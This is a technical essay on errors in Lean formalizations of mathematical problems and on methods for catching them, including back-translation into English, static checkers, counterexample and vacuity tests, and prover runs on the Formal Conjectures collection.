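`f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ, and it is defined for every i, including values above the degree of f, where it is 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the condition that `f.coeff i` is odd for every i. For example, 3x² + x + 5 fails because its coefficient of x³ is 0. If "odd coefficients" is formalized this way, a theorem about all such polynomials is vacuous, and a theorem that one exists is false.

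An idiomatic translation of the definition, "all coefficients of f are odd", is almost identical to the English comment above it. A literal translation is "for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd". A reader could find the error from the literal version by considering powers above the degree of f, but most would probably take it for a fussy way of saying the same thing. If the translator renders only the theorem, the reader will see "if f has odd coefficients" and never see how that condition is defined.

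The error in the next definition is hidden even in a literal translation. A group has polynomial growth if it has a finite set of generators such that the number of elements reachable in at most n steps grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Each step multiplies by a generator or its inverse. The last part of the Lean definition originally included the case n = 0.

```
-- faulty
∃ (C : ℝ) (d : ℕ), C > 0 ∧
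  ∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
-- corrected
∃ (C : ℝ) (d : ℕ), C > 0 ∧
  ∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

The identity is the only element reachable in zero steps. But C × 0ᵈ is 0 for every positive d, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. It can hold only if d = 0, because Lean takes 0⁰ to be 1. The bound is then the constant C, and only a finite group stays below a constant. Because one condition is missing, the definition of "polynomial growth" covers only finite groups. It excludes the integers under addition, and Gromov's theorem, a deep result about the structure of groups with polynomial growth, becomes a trivial statement about finite groups.

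The literal rendering is "there are a number C > 0 and a natural number d such that, for every n, the growth function at n is at most C times nᵈ". This could come from a textbook. A reader will find the error only by substituting n = 0, and has no reason to try that from the English alone.

Zero causes a similar error in an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. One hypothesis in the Lean version is that N is minimal.

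```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis translates literally as "no N′ smaller than N is a period of W" and idiomatically as "N is the minimal period of W". Both are natural ways to state what the problem requires, and neither shows the error. The formal statement allows N′ to be 0, and 0 is a period of every word, since shifting a word by no places leaves it unchanged. The hypothesis is therefore contradictory, and the theorem is vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and concludes the theorem from it, without any combinatorics. Requiring N′ to be positive fixes the hypothesis.

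In a FormalMath item about a sequence of natural numbers, the source text's hypothesis is that the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n equals 2ⁿ for every positive integer n. The goal is to prove that n divides aₙ. In the Lean version, the hypothesis covers every natural number n, including 0. Mathlib gives 0 no divisors, so at n = 0 the sum is empty and the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, which makes this theorem vacuous too. The rendering has "every natural number" where the source has "every positive integer", and since many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, few would question the difference.

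A familiar word can hide an error just as well as a number can. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets (subgroups or shifted copies of them), all of different sizes, so that each element lies in exactly one. The first Lean version asked for a `Partition` of the group.

```
∃ (P : Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G)), 1 < P.parts.ncard ∧ …
```

The parts of a partition ordinarily cover a set without overlapping, but when Lean's `Partition` is applied to subgroups, the parts only have to generate the whole group and be independent of one another. In the group of numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group, so Lean counts them as a partition, even though they share 0 and miss 1 and 5. The answer to the faulty question is "yes" for this group but "no" for a group of two elements.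 The faulty theorem makes one claim about every group with more than one element, so it is false with either answer.

A translator would naturally write "partition" for `Partition`, and the reader would see nothing wrong. Neither would notice the error unless the translator or the reader knew the definition or looked it up. The maintainers replaced `Partition` with a new definition of an exact covering, which requires the cosets to be disjoint and their union to be the whole group.

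Ordinary English also leaves conditions unstated. One problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to prove that, given 997 points in the plane with the midpoint of every two coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first CombiBench version represented the points as a function from 997 labels to the plane. Such a function can send every label to the same point, which leaves only one red point, so the theorem was false. "Given 997 points in the plane" is a fair rendering and agrees with the source, but in English it implies 997 different points. "Given 997 points, some of which may coincide" would have exposed the error. The same version also paired each point with itself, which coloured the original points red as well. A literal rendering shows this second error as "for any two labels, possibly equal".

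If the source's English is ambiguous, a translation back from Lean can match it even when the formal statement uses the wrong reading. The website's text for Erdős Problem 288 suggests that a result about two intervals may also hold for "any k intervals". In *Erdős Problem 288*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Rao (2025) asked whether this meant "for every k" or "for some k". The formalizer must choose one to state the result in Lean. If the translator then turns that quantifier back into "any", the translation will match the source whichever reading the formalizer chose.

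### Errors that match the source

Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some element of A plus some element of B must be composite. The first Lean version, trimmed here, was stated for every N from 1 upwards.

```
-- faulty
∀ᵉ (N ≥ 1) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), …
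-- corrected
∀ᶠ N in Filter.atTop,
  ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), …
```

When N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to the faulty question is "no". Green meant the question for large N, as experts in the field would understand, and `∀ᶠ N in Filter.atTop` means "for all sufficiently large N". Excluding N = 1 would not have been enough, because the same problem occurs at N = 4. Each set then needs at least two elements, and A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4} give only the primes 3, 5 and 7 as sums.

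Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 58*, a page of the collection's documentation, displays the faulty theorem above the English question, and the two do not conflict. A literal rendering would be "let N be at least 1, and let A and B be subsets of {1, …, N} with at least N^0.49 elements each; does A + B always contain a composite number?" An idiomatic one would only drop "let N be at least 1". A reader who knows the field might object that such questions are always about large N, but that objection comes from the reader's own knowledge rather than the comparison. The error here involves an implicit convention. It differs from the 997 points example, where a more careful rendering would have departed from the ordinary meaning of the source.

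Some errors could belong to either this kind or the next. The website for Erdős Problem 128 had "subgraph" where Erdős's paper has "induced subgraph", meaning one that keeps every edge between the vertices it contains. Without that restriction the problem is trivial. The maintainers count this as an implicit convention but add that it could also be a reporting error. The Lean version had other faults, including a vertex set quantified in the wrong place, as in Problem 944. Fixing them took several rounds of corrections, so it is worth continuing to check a statement after finding one error.

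Erdős Problem 918 is a clear example of a reporting error. It concerns infinite graphs, and ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ denote the three smallest infinite sizes, with ℵ₀ being the size of the set of natural numbers. In the version that Erdős and András Hajnal published in 1968, the problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ whose subgraphs with ℵ₁ vertices all have chromatic number at most ℵ₀. A paper by Erdős a year later leaves out "at most", and a draft formalization followed the shorter wording.

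```
-- faulty
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1),
  (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ_ 0
-- corrected
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1),
  (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ_ 0
```

The two symbols make the difference between an open problem and an easy exercise. Suppose a graph met the faulty condition. Any ℵ₁ of its vertices can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours, and since ℵ₁ is larger than ℵ₀, some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them. No edge joins two vertices of the same colour, so the subgraph on the vertices of that colour needs only one colour, not the ℵ₀ that the condition requires. So no such graph exists, and the answer to the faulty version is "no".

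A literal translation of the draft has "chromatic number equal to ℵ₀" and an idiomatic one has "chromatic number ℵ₀". Both match the later paper, so only someone who checked the 1968 paper would have noticed a difference. But the ambiguity came to light when the prover AlphaProof and people commenting on the problem's website found trivial solutions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* now has the corrected wording and cites both papers.

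The only mathematical error in the count is in Erdős Problem 728. In the source text, the problem is whether, for any positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b both exceed εn, a + b exceeds n + C log n, and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. The Lean version copied this statement.

```
∀ (ε C : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (hC : 0 < C), ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  …  -- the size of a and b, and the divisibility
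  a + b > n + C * Real.log n
```

If ε is less than 1, one can take a = b = n. Both products then equal n! n!, so one divides the other, and 2n exceeds n + C log n once n is large. The problem is interesting only if a + b is also not much bigger than n, so the corrected version adds the upper bound n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. It also restricts the claim to small ε. Any accurate translation of the original code, however literal, reproduces the original question along with its flaw. A reader could find the flaw by trying a = b = n, but that requires working on the problem rather than comparing two texts.

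A single item can contain both visible and unreachable errors. One such item in ProverBench, a set of 325 competition and textbook problems, concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. According to the source text, these solutions satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

```
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
  x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
    x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
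```

The Lean version never connects u with y − 2x. A literal translation, "for all integers x, y and u and every natural number n", makes this visible. The source text is also wrong, because it swaps x and u. For the solution x = 1, y = 4, u is 2, and 2 + 1√3 is (2 + √3)¹, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. If a reviewer corrected only the first error by tying u to y − 2x, the Lean version would match the source more closely, but the resulting statement would be false.

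Formalization sometimes exposes such flaws and leads to a better source text. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values free of (k − 2)th powers. After several attempts to formalize it, the problem's website added conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* also regularly send corrections to the Erdős problems website.

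### How the kinds divide

Roughly, misrepresentation and syntactic errors are mostly visible, semantic errors are mostly hidden, and the other kinds are mostly unreachable. By this grouping, about 51% of the 291 fixed errors are visible, 35% are hidden and 13% are unreachable. The maintainers did not classify errors this way, and the boundaries are not strict, as the Sylow subgroup and the 997 points show.

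The true share of unreachable errors may well be higher than 13%, because that figure counts only errors that somebody found. When a flawed statement agrees with its source, a reviewer comparing the two sees no discrepancy. The error is usually discovered when someone proves or disproves the statement, which is least likely for the hard open problems that make up much of the collection. Hidden errors are easier to catch, because a translator can make many of them visible by spelling out zero cases, rounding and library definitions.

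| Kind | Visible in a literal rendering | Hidden by correct prose | Unreachable by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Usually: the vertex set in Problem 944, the missing equality case | If a familiar term implies the missing condition: "Sylow subgroup" | No, because the source text is explicit |
| Semantic | If the rendering spells out what Lean does: "rounded down", "including 0" | Usually: odd coefficients, polynomial growth, minimal period, partition | No, because the source text is explicit |
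| Syntactic | Usually: the bracket in Problem 1054 | If the translator tidies up the formula | No, because the source text is explicit |
| Implicit convention | Seldom | If ordinary usage implies the condition: 997 points | Usually: Green's Problem 58 |
| Reporting | Only against the original publication | Seldom | Usually: Problem 918 |
| Mathematical | No | No | Yes: Problem 728 |

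## Finding false and empty statements before anyone reads them

Software can find many of these errors without translating the statements into English. It can test whether a subtraction might truncate, whether a small number is a counterexample, or whether the hypotheses contradict each other. The cheapest checks cost almost nothing, while a serious attempt to prove or disprove a research problem can cost hundreds of dollars. It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first and have people read only the statements that pass.

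### Undeclared variables

The first check is a compiler setting. By default, when a statement contains an undeclared name, Lean may add a hidden variable for it instead of reporting an error. For example, if someone wants to restrict `down_up` to positive n but types m by mistake, Lean may add m as a new variable.

```
theorem down_up_pos (n : ℕ) (h : (0 : ℕ) < m) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

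Lean treats this as a claim about every n and every positive m. The hypothesis no longer restricts n, so the theorem is false at n = 0. The line `set_option autoImplicit false` turns the feature off, so Lean rejects the undeclared m. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the setting for benchmarks because language models write most of the statements. Without it, a mistyped name may go unnoticed until someone finds the theorem trivial or impossible to prove.

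The setting does not help when the wrong name belongs to another variable in the same statement. For example, the Lean version of Erdős Problem 480 had m ≠ 0 where it needed n ≠ 0.

### Static checkers

A static checker looks for suspicious patterns in a statement without trying to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 of them as Lean programs. A typical checker searches the expression Lean builds from the code for one operation, such as subtraction of natural numbers. When it finds one, it forms the guard, the condition under which the operation gives the ordinary mathematical result. It reports the operation only if it can't prove the guard from the hypotheses.

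| Pattern | What Lean returns outside the usual range | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| a − b, natural numbers | 0 if b is larger than a | b ≤ a |
| a / b | 0 if b is 0 | b ≠ 0 |
| Remainder of a divided by b | a if b is 0 | b ≠ 0 |
| Square root of x | 0 if x is negative | 0 ≤ x |
| Logarithm of x | log \|x\| if x is negative, 0 if x is 0 | 0 < x |

Even specialists get these default values wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the logarithm of every negative number as 0, but Mathlib defines it as the logarithm of the number's absolute value.

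The checkers try to prove each guard with three standard tactics. `assumption` looks for it among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies it with facts from the library, and `omega` solves linear problems about whole numbers. In `down_up`, the pattern matches n − 1 and the guard is 1 ≤ n. Nothing in the statement implies this guard, so the checker reports it. If the statement includes the hypothesis 0 < n, `omega` proves the guard and the checker reports nothing, even though the two are written differently.

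Other checkers look for claims about every element of an empty type and for variables that the claim never uses. An unused variable often means a condition got lost.

The checkers produced 4,833 findings when run on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,300 statements. Division by zero accounts for 1,518 of the findings and truncated subtraction for 796. These totals count some statements several times, because seven of the 13 releases are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain identical statements.

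Ammanamanchi and colleagues class 398 of the findings as proven, but half of these, 199, are `axiom` declarations in a single benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Axioms don't belong in a benchmark, because a solver can simply cite them, but they aren't necessarily misformalizations. The example they give asserts that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true, as multiplying both sides by 1 + a shows. The other 199 proven findings, which include 79 counterexamples, amount to about 2% of the statements. Most of the human audits found far higher error rates, so a clean report from static checkers is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

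The remaining 4,435 findings are only warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms, in which the checker had missed an existing guard. The tactics prove only about 60% of valid guards. They tend to miss guards that are part of a type, such as a type of positive real numbers, or inside a definition elsewhere in the file. A warning can also be harmless when there is no guard. For example, the claim n − 1 ≤ n triggers a warning, but it is true whether or not subtraction truncates.

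To remove false warnings, they asked language models to look for guards that the tactics had missed. GPT-5.2 reduced the ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277, and they report that it kept every warning they knew to be real. On the labelled set, however, it dismissed 7 of the 42 real warnings, so the 150 ProverBench warnings it removed probably include some real ones.

### Counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses

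A counterexample search replaces the variables with concrete values and computes whether the claim holds. The Lean checker tries integers from −10 to 10, short lists and values from other small finite domains. It would refute `down_up` at n = 0. A counterexample proves the statement false, but the search works only on claims that Lean can evaluate, which excludes most statements about objects such as continuous functions.

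Isabelle users have had tools like this for well over a decade. Quickcheck tests a claim on random values. Nitpick, which Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow presented in 2010, looks for a small finite structure in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Suppose a formal statement claims that ab = ba in every group. To look for a counterexample with six elements, one can introduce a yes-or-no variable for each possible equation ab = c, 216 in all. The group laws, and the requirement that some pair does not commute, become constraints on these variables. A SAT solver, which searches for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of constraints, can then find the multiplication table of the six-element group of permutations of three objects. A search like this won't find a counterexample if every counterexample is infinite.

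Lean's type system is richer than Isabelle's, which makes such tools harder to build. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention one attempt, Chako, which connects Lean to an external model finder, but they add that many benchmark defects are beyond current model finders.

A vacuous statement has no counterexample, so it needs a separate test. Given a theorem of the form "if H then C", the vacuity checker ignores C and tries to prove that H is impossible. Its tactics succeed when the hypotheses are x < 0 and x > 0, but they can miss less obvious contradictions. In the CombiBench problem about periodic words, for example, finding the contradiction requires thinking to set N′ to 0. A stronger version of the test replaces C with `False` and gives the resulting statement to a full prover.

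The hypotheses may be contradictory even if the prover fails to find a contradiction. An example that satisfies all of them shows that they are consistent, and a formalizer can often supply one in a line or two. Contradictory hypotheses aren't always a mistake, though. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem studies a curve built from a supposed counterexample. No counterexample exists, so every statement about that curve is vacuous, and its formalization should be too.

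### Test lemmas

These checks may miss a fault in a new definition, because each line can be reasonable by itself. Test lemmas, which are small facts that should be easy to prove if the definition is right, can help find such faults. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test lemmas, along with 608 statements that develop the basic theory of its definitions. Lean can prove many of the tests by direct computation.

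An obvious test of the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients is to prove that 3x² + x + 5 qualifies, and that proof would have failed. For polynomial growth, one could test that the integers under addition qualify. Both definitions were too narrow. A definition that is too broad will pass every test of this kind, so a good set of tests also includes objects that should not qualify. Trying to prove that {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} do not partition the numbers from 0 to 5 would have exposed the problem with `Partition`.

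Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, made such tests compulsory for their proving system, AlphaProof Nexus. They used the language model Gemini to formalize 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences. Before attempting a question, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gives the correct first few terms. This catches a definition that starts at the wrong index or follows the wrong rule, but it does not test the conjecture about the sequence, so a wrong quantifier there would pass. People therefore still reviewed the results, and they found that the system had proved 44 correctly formalized conjectures that had not been proved before.

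### Proving and disproving every statement

The most demanding check is to try to solve the whole statement with a prover. *Formal Conjectures* regularly does this across its collection, and its maintainers inspect whatever the provers find. If a solved statement is faithful, they relabel the problem as solved. Otherwise, they revise the statement and try the new version in the next run. They report that these inspections mainly turn up misformalizations.

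This works because a proof of a long-standing open problem is surprising, and a faulty statement is one likely explanation. That explanation is becoming less likely as provers improve. In one frozen subset of 100 open problems, the maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, 13 of them with formal proofs. A surprising proof is therefore still a reason to reread the statement, but no longer strong evidence that it is wrong.

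Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems then in the collection. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and experts then checked that the Lean statement of each solved problem captured the original. The run did not show whether the other 344 problems were stated correctly.

Two of the nine, problems 125 and 741(i), exposed an ambiguity in how the source texts used the word "density" for a set of whole numbers. Natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. If that share keeps rising and falling, the limit may not exist. The lower and upper densities, the smallest and largest values that the share keeps returning close to, always exist. The system first found proofs that took "density" to mean natural density. Problem 125 now specifies lower density and 741(i) specifies upper density, and the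 system solved those versions too.

Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what they meant. The system solved Problem 57 on Ben Green's list, taking the functions to be real-valued, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it was one.

### Erdős Problem 124

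The best-known case of a prover exposing a flawed statement began with the announcement of a proof. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean by itself. Boris Alexeev had given it the statement from *Formal Conjectures*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited.

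The problem starts with some bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The claim is that every natural number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. The powers include 1, the zeroth power of every base, so a sum over three bases can use 1 up to three times.

This version has a short proof, which lists the powers of all the bases in increasing order. Let P be the next power to be added. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, up to but not including some power dᵉ that is at least P. Their sum is (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (P − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives a total T, which is at least P − 1 by the condition on the fractions. Suppose every number from 0 to T can be made from the listed powers. Then including P gives every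 number from P to P + T as well, and there is no gap because P is at most T + 1. Repeating this step reaches every natural number.

The proof above needs the 1s that come from zeroth powers. In a 1996 paper, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li asked a harder question that excludes zeroth powers and requires the bases to have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, no sum then equals 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the question can only be about sufficiently large numbers. The proof above fails at its first step in this version. In *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, cameronfreer's notes accompanying another Lean formalization distinguish the "solved/weak" version from this open conjecture.

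Published accounts of what was wrong with the Lean statement seem to conflict. *Formal Conjectures* describes an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the statement a misformalization that is weaker than Erdős intended. But in the thread that Nguyễn started, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, wrote that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős had posed in two 1997 problem collections, though it was easier than the one in the 1996 paper.

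These accounts describe two separate faults. The extra hypothesis was a mistake in the Lean code, but it did no harm because the proof never used it. The easier problem came from Erdős's own later texts, which left out the restriction on the powers. Removing that restriction makes the sums easier to find because more powers are allowed in them, whereas removing a hypothesis normally makes a theorem harder to prove.

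Whether the statement was a misformalization depends on which text counts as the source. Apart from the harmless hypothesis, it matched the 1997 version but not the 1996 conjecture. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are right only if Erdős still had the harder version in mind in 1997. Bloom thinks Erdős may have had it in mind and miswritten the problem, but calls this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

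Comparing a back-translation of the formal statement with the 1997 text could have revealed the extra hypothesis, which didn't matter, but not the missing restriction, which made the problem easy.

### Wrong but not false

About half of the unfaithful statements that *Ground False* found in ProofNet are not false, so no counterexample or disproof exists for them. The same is true of ten of the 14 unfaithful statements in the frozen subset of solved problems and supporting facts from *Formal Conjectures*. A prover may well prove such statements. An easy proof is a useful warning mainly when the problem is supposed to be hard, and a proof of a textbook exercise raises no suspicion because exercises are supposed to be provable.

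One mechanical test catches some of these statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that ask for a value and have exactly one correct answer. For each problem, a prover works with eight versions of the formal statement, one with the correct answer and seven with wrong ones. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the statement must be unfaithful. This exposes vacuous statements, for which every answer is provable, and statements too weak to determine the answer.

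Two judges examined about 225 statements that the test had flagged. Both judged 187 of them unfaithful and 17 faithful, and they changed their minds about the 17 only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers to each. Since each problem has only one answer, the test had caught 17 errors that both judges missed. When the capable model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, the test flagged only 1.8% of the problems. A low rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because an unfaithful statement can still have a single provable answer.

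Most theorems don't ask for an answer, so there is no answer to vary. For example, the theorem `up_down` states that (n + 1) − 1 = n. It declares its only variable, and `omega` can prove that its subtraction never truncates. It has no hypotheses that could contradict each other and no counterexample, and any prover can prove it. But if the source text was "(n − 1) + 1 = n", `up_down` is the wrong theorem, and only comparing the two would reveal the error.

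## Writing the rendering so that errors survive in it

A back-translation is useful for checking only if it reproduces the mistakes in the Lean code. Most work on translating Lean into English has other purposes, such as documenting a library or producing training data, where the translator can usually assume that the formal statement is correct. A translator who assumes this about a faulty statement describes the theorem its author had in mind instead of the one the code states.

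### How accurate the translations are

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which OpenAI's Codex tried to translate into English 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions chosen by an Isabelle expert. It produced reasonably coherent English for 36 of them, and 29 of the 38 translations (76%) were more or less correct. Its success rate in the other direction was only 25%. Meek and colleagues cite this result as a reason for using back-translation, but the gap is hard to interpret because the 76% is for library statements and the 25% is for competition problems. "More or less correct" is also a lenient standard for a text meant to expose small errors.

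*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system for undergraduate mathematics that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and shows the student an English version of the Lean code. Experts judged 40 of 1,155 steps unfaithful, and the translation from Lean into English contributed to only four of those.

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for formalizing research mathematics and also treats translation from Lean into English as the easier direction. A formal statement already has everything written down, whereas a translator into Lean must supply types and conditions that the English leaves out. The paper reports that translation into English fails "mostly by omission or paraphrase drift", meaning that the translation leaves out details or rewords the statement in a way that changes what it says.

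Omissions like these do little harm in training data but can make a check give the wrong result. Meek and colleagues found that one AI-written theorem assumed a bound on a matrix norm that was not in the textbook. A rendering that drops the bound matches the textbook and hides the error. If the rendering instead drops a hypothesis that the textbook and the code share, the comparison raises a false alarm.

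A translator's accuracy on correct statements is also weak evidence of its accuracy on faulty ones. A translator that always wrote the well-known theorem closest to the code would score very well on Mathlib, where nearly every statement is right, but it would hide most of the errors in a bad benchmark.

### Silent repair

A garbled translation will probably cause a false alarm in the comparison, but if the translator replaces a faulty statement with the correct one, the comparison won't reveal the error. The best measurements of this second failure, called silent repair, concern translation into Lean.

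In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors disappear in translation. They took reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as valid, altered each step so that it should no longer be valid, and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of an invalid step is false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the error had been lost. All four models specially trained for formalization often lost errors, and the better they were at translating correct steps, the more errors they lost. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, lost significantly fewer.

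These counts are lower bounds, because a prover can fail to prove a true statement. But when an altered step becomes provable, the formalizer has not always corrected the error. In one step, where 51 had replaced 45, the formalizer Kimina declared x a natural number instead of a real number. One of the hypotheses was 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the statement was vacuously true and therefore provable.

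The same pattern appears in student proofs, where the errors were not planted. Guo and colleagues report that 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) were translated unfaithfully, compared with 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). Part of the cause was the loop that sends Lean's error messages back to the model, because the model sometimes fixed the student's mistake while fixing the code. Models also add things that the original doesn't contain. Ospanov and colleagues gave o4-mini a 1960 IMO problem that asks for an answer. The model worked out the answer and put it in the Lean theorem, which made the theorem much easier to prove.

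A translation out of Lean doesn't have to compile, so these results carry over only in part. There seems to be no equally direct measurement for back-translation, but *ARIA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model misreading Lean in this way. Its checker compares Lean code directly with the source text. One source text was about Q₈, the quaternion group with eight elements, but the Lean version used `QuaternionGroup 1`, which in Mathlib is a cyclic group with four elements (Q₈ is `QuaternionGroup 2`). Without access to Mathlib's definitions, the checker reported a perfect match, on the grounds that the comment and context implied that `QuaternionGroup 1` was the name for Q₈.

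A language model probably repairs errors because it favours text similar to its training data. For example, Fermat's little theorem implies that an odd prime p divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1. If the Lean version requires only that p be odd, it is false, since 9 does not divide 2⁸ − 1 = 255. But textbooks often follow "let p be an odd" with "prime", so a model translating the Lean version may add the word and hide the error. This explanation is a conjecture. It predicts that models repair famous theorems more often than obscure ones, which an experimenter could test by planting the same kinds of error in both.

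### Hiding the source text

The simplest precaution is to keep the source text away from the translator. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about altered logic puzzles, instead gives the translating model both the altered formula and the original sentence, and has it revise the sentence to fit. If the order of two books has changed, the model changes only "right" to "left". This works well when the experimenter knows what changed and wants to avoid needless rewording. In a check, it would bias the result towards agreement, because the rendering would keep the source's wording wherever the model overlooked a difference.

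Meek and colleagues used a blind translator, which received only the Lean statement, its kind (theorem, lemma or definition) and its name. But a name like `imo_1983_p6` in miniF2F identifies the exact olympiad problem, so a model could add the missing equality case from memory. Comments are riskier still. In *Formal Conjectures*, the comment above a theorem is normally the source text, so a translator that receives the whole file is not blind.

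Before translation, someone should delete the comments and give the theorem a neutral name. Definitions written for the theorem need neutral names too, because the translator can infer the author's intent from a name like `HasOddCoeffs`. The rest of the code has to stay, including variables declared earlier in the file, since such variables caused the error in Erdős Problem 944. A model may still recognize a famous theorem by its formula and silently correct an error in the statement, so these steps reduce that risk but don't remove it.

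It also helps to translate Lean's printout of the statement instead of the text the formalizer typed. Lean can display the types of numbers and put brackets around every operation. The printout of `1/2 < n/9` then shows that the numbers are natural numbers, and `f 1/2` appears as `(f 1) / 2`, so the translator doesn't have to work out how Lean parsed the code.

### Unfolding definitions

A translator that sees only the theorem has to guess what its terms mean. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *HERALD* when they translated Mathlib into English to create training data. If a theorem used a definition that had no English version yet, the model often made up a meaning, which distorted the translation of the theorem. They solved this by sorting Mathlib by dependency and translating each definition before anything that used it.

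They also gave the model Mathlib's comments, neighbouring statements, and the most similar theorem from a set of 1,000 that people had annotated. This context suits a carefully reviewed library. It is riskier for a doubtful statement, because the model may follow the English version of a similar, correct theorem and silently correct the error. Unlike definitions, which establish what the code means, comments and similar theorems are mostly evidence of what it was meant to mean.

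Wang and colleagues measured how much definitions help. Their checker lists every library term in a formal statement and looks up its type and an English description. They compared it with a version that skips this step, using the same language model and 69 formal statements in advanced algebra, 17 of which experts had labelled as flawed. At the lenient setting, the checker caught 12 of the 17 with definitions and 3 without. At the strict setting, it caught 15 with them and 7 without. The test used direct comparison, so the result applies to back-translation only by analogy, though a translator also needs to know what `QuaternionGroup 1` means. The sample of 17 flawed statements is also small.

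Definitions also reveal when a formalizer has put arguments in the wrong places. One source text describes an algebra with elements i and j such that i² = A and j² = B. The Lean version, with some type annotations omitted, has `QuaternionAlgebra ℝ A B 1`. Mathlib's definition takes three parameters a, b and c, and sets i² = a + bi and j² = c, so the code describes an algebra in which i² = A + Bi and j² = 1. A translator without the definition could easily miss this and write "the real quaternion algebra with parameters A and B". The version of the checker without definitions accepted this statement.

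The looked-up descriptions can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues used descriptions that a language model wrote for the Herald dataset. A description can leave out the important fact, as LeanSearch's entry for truncated subtraction does. It is safer to give the translator each definition's code along with its description.

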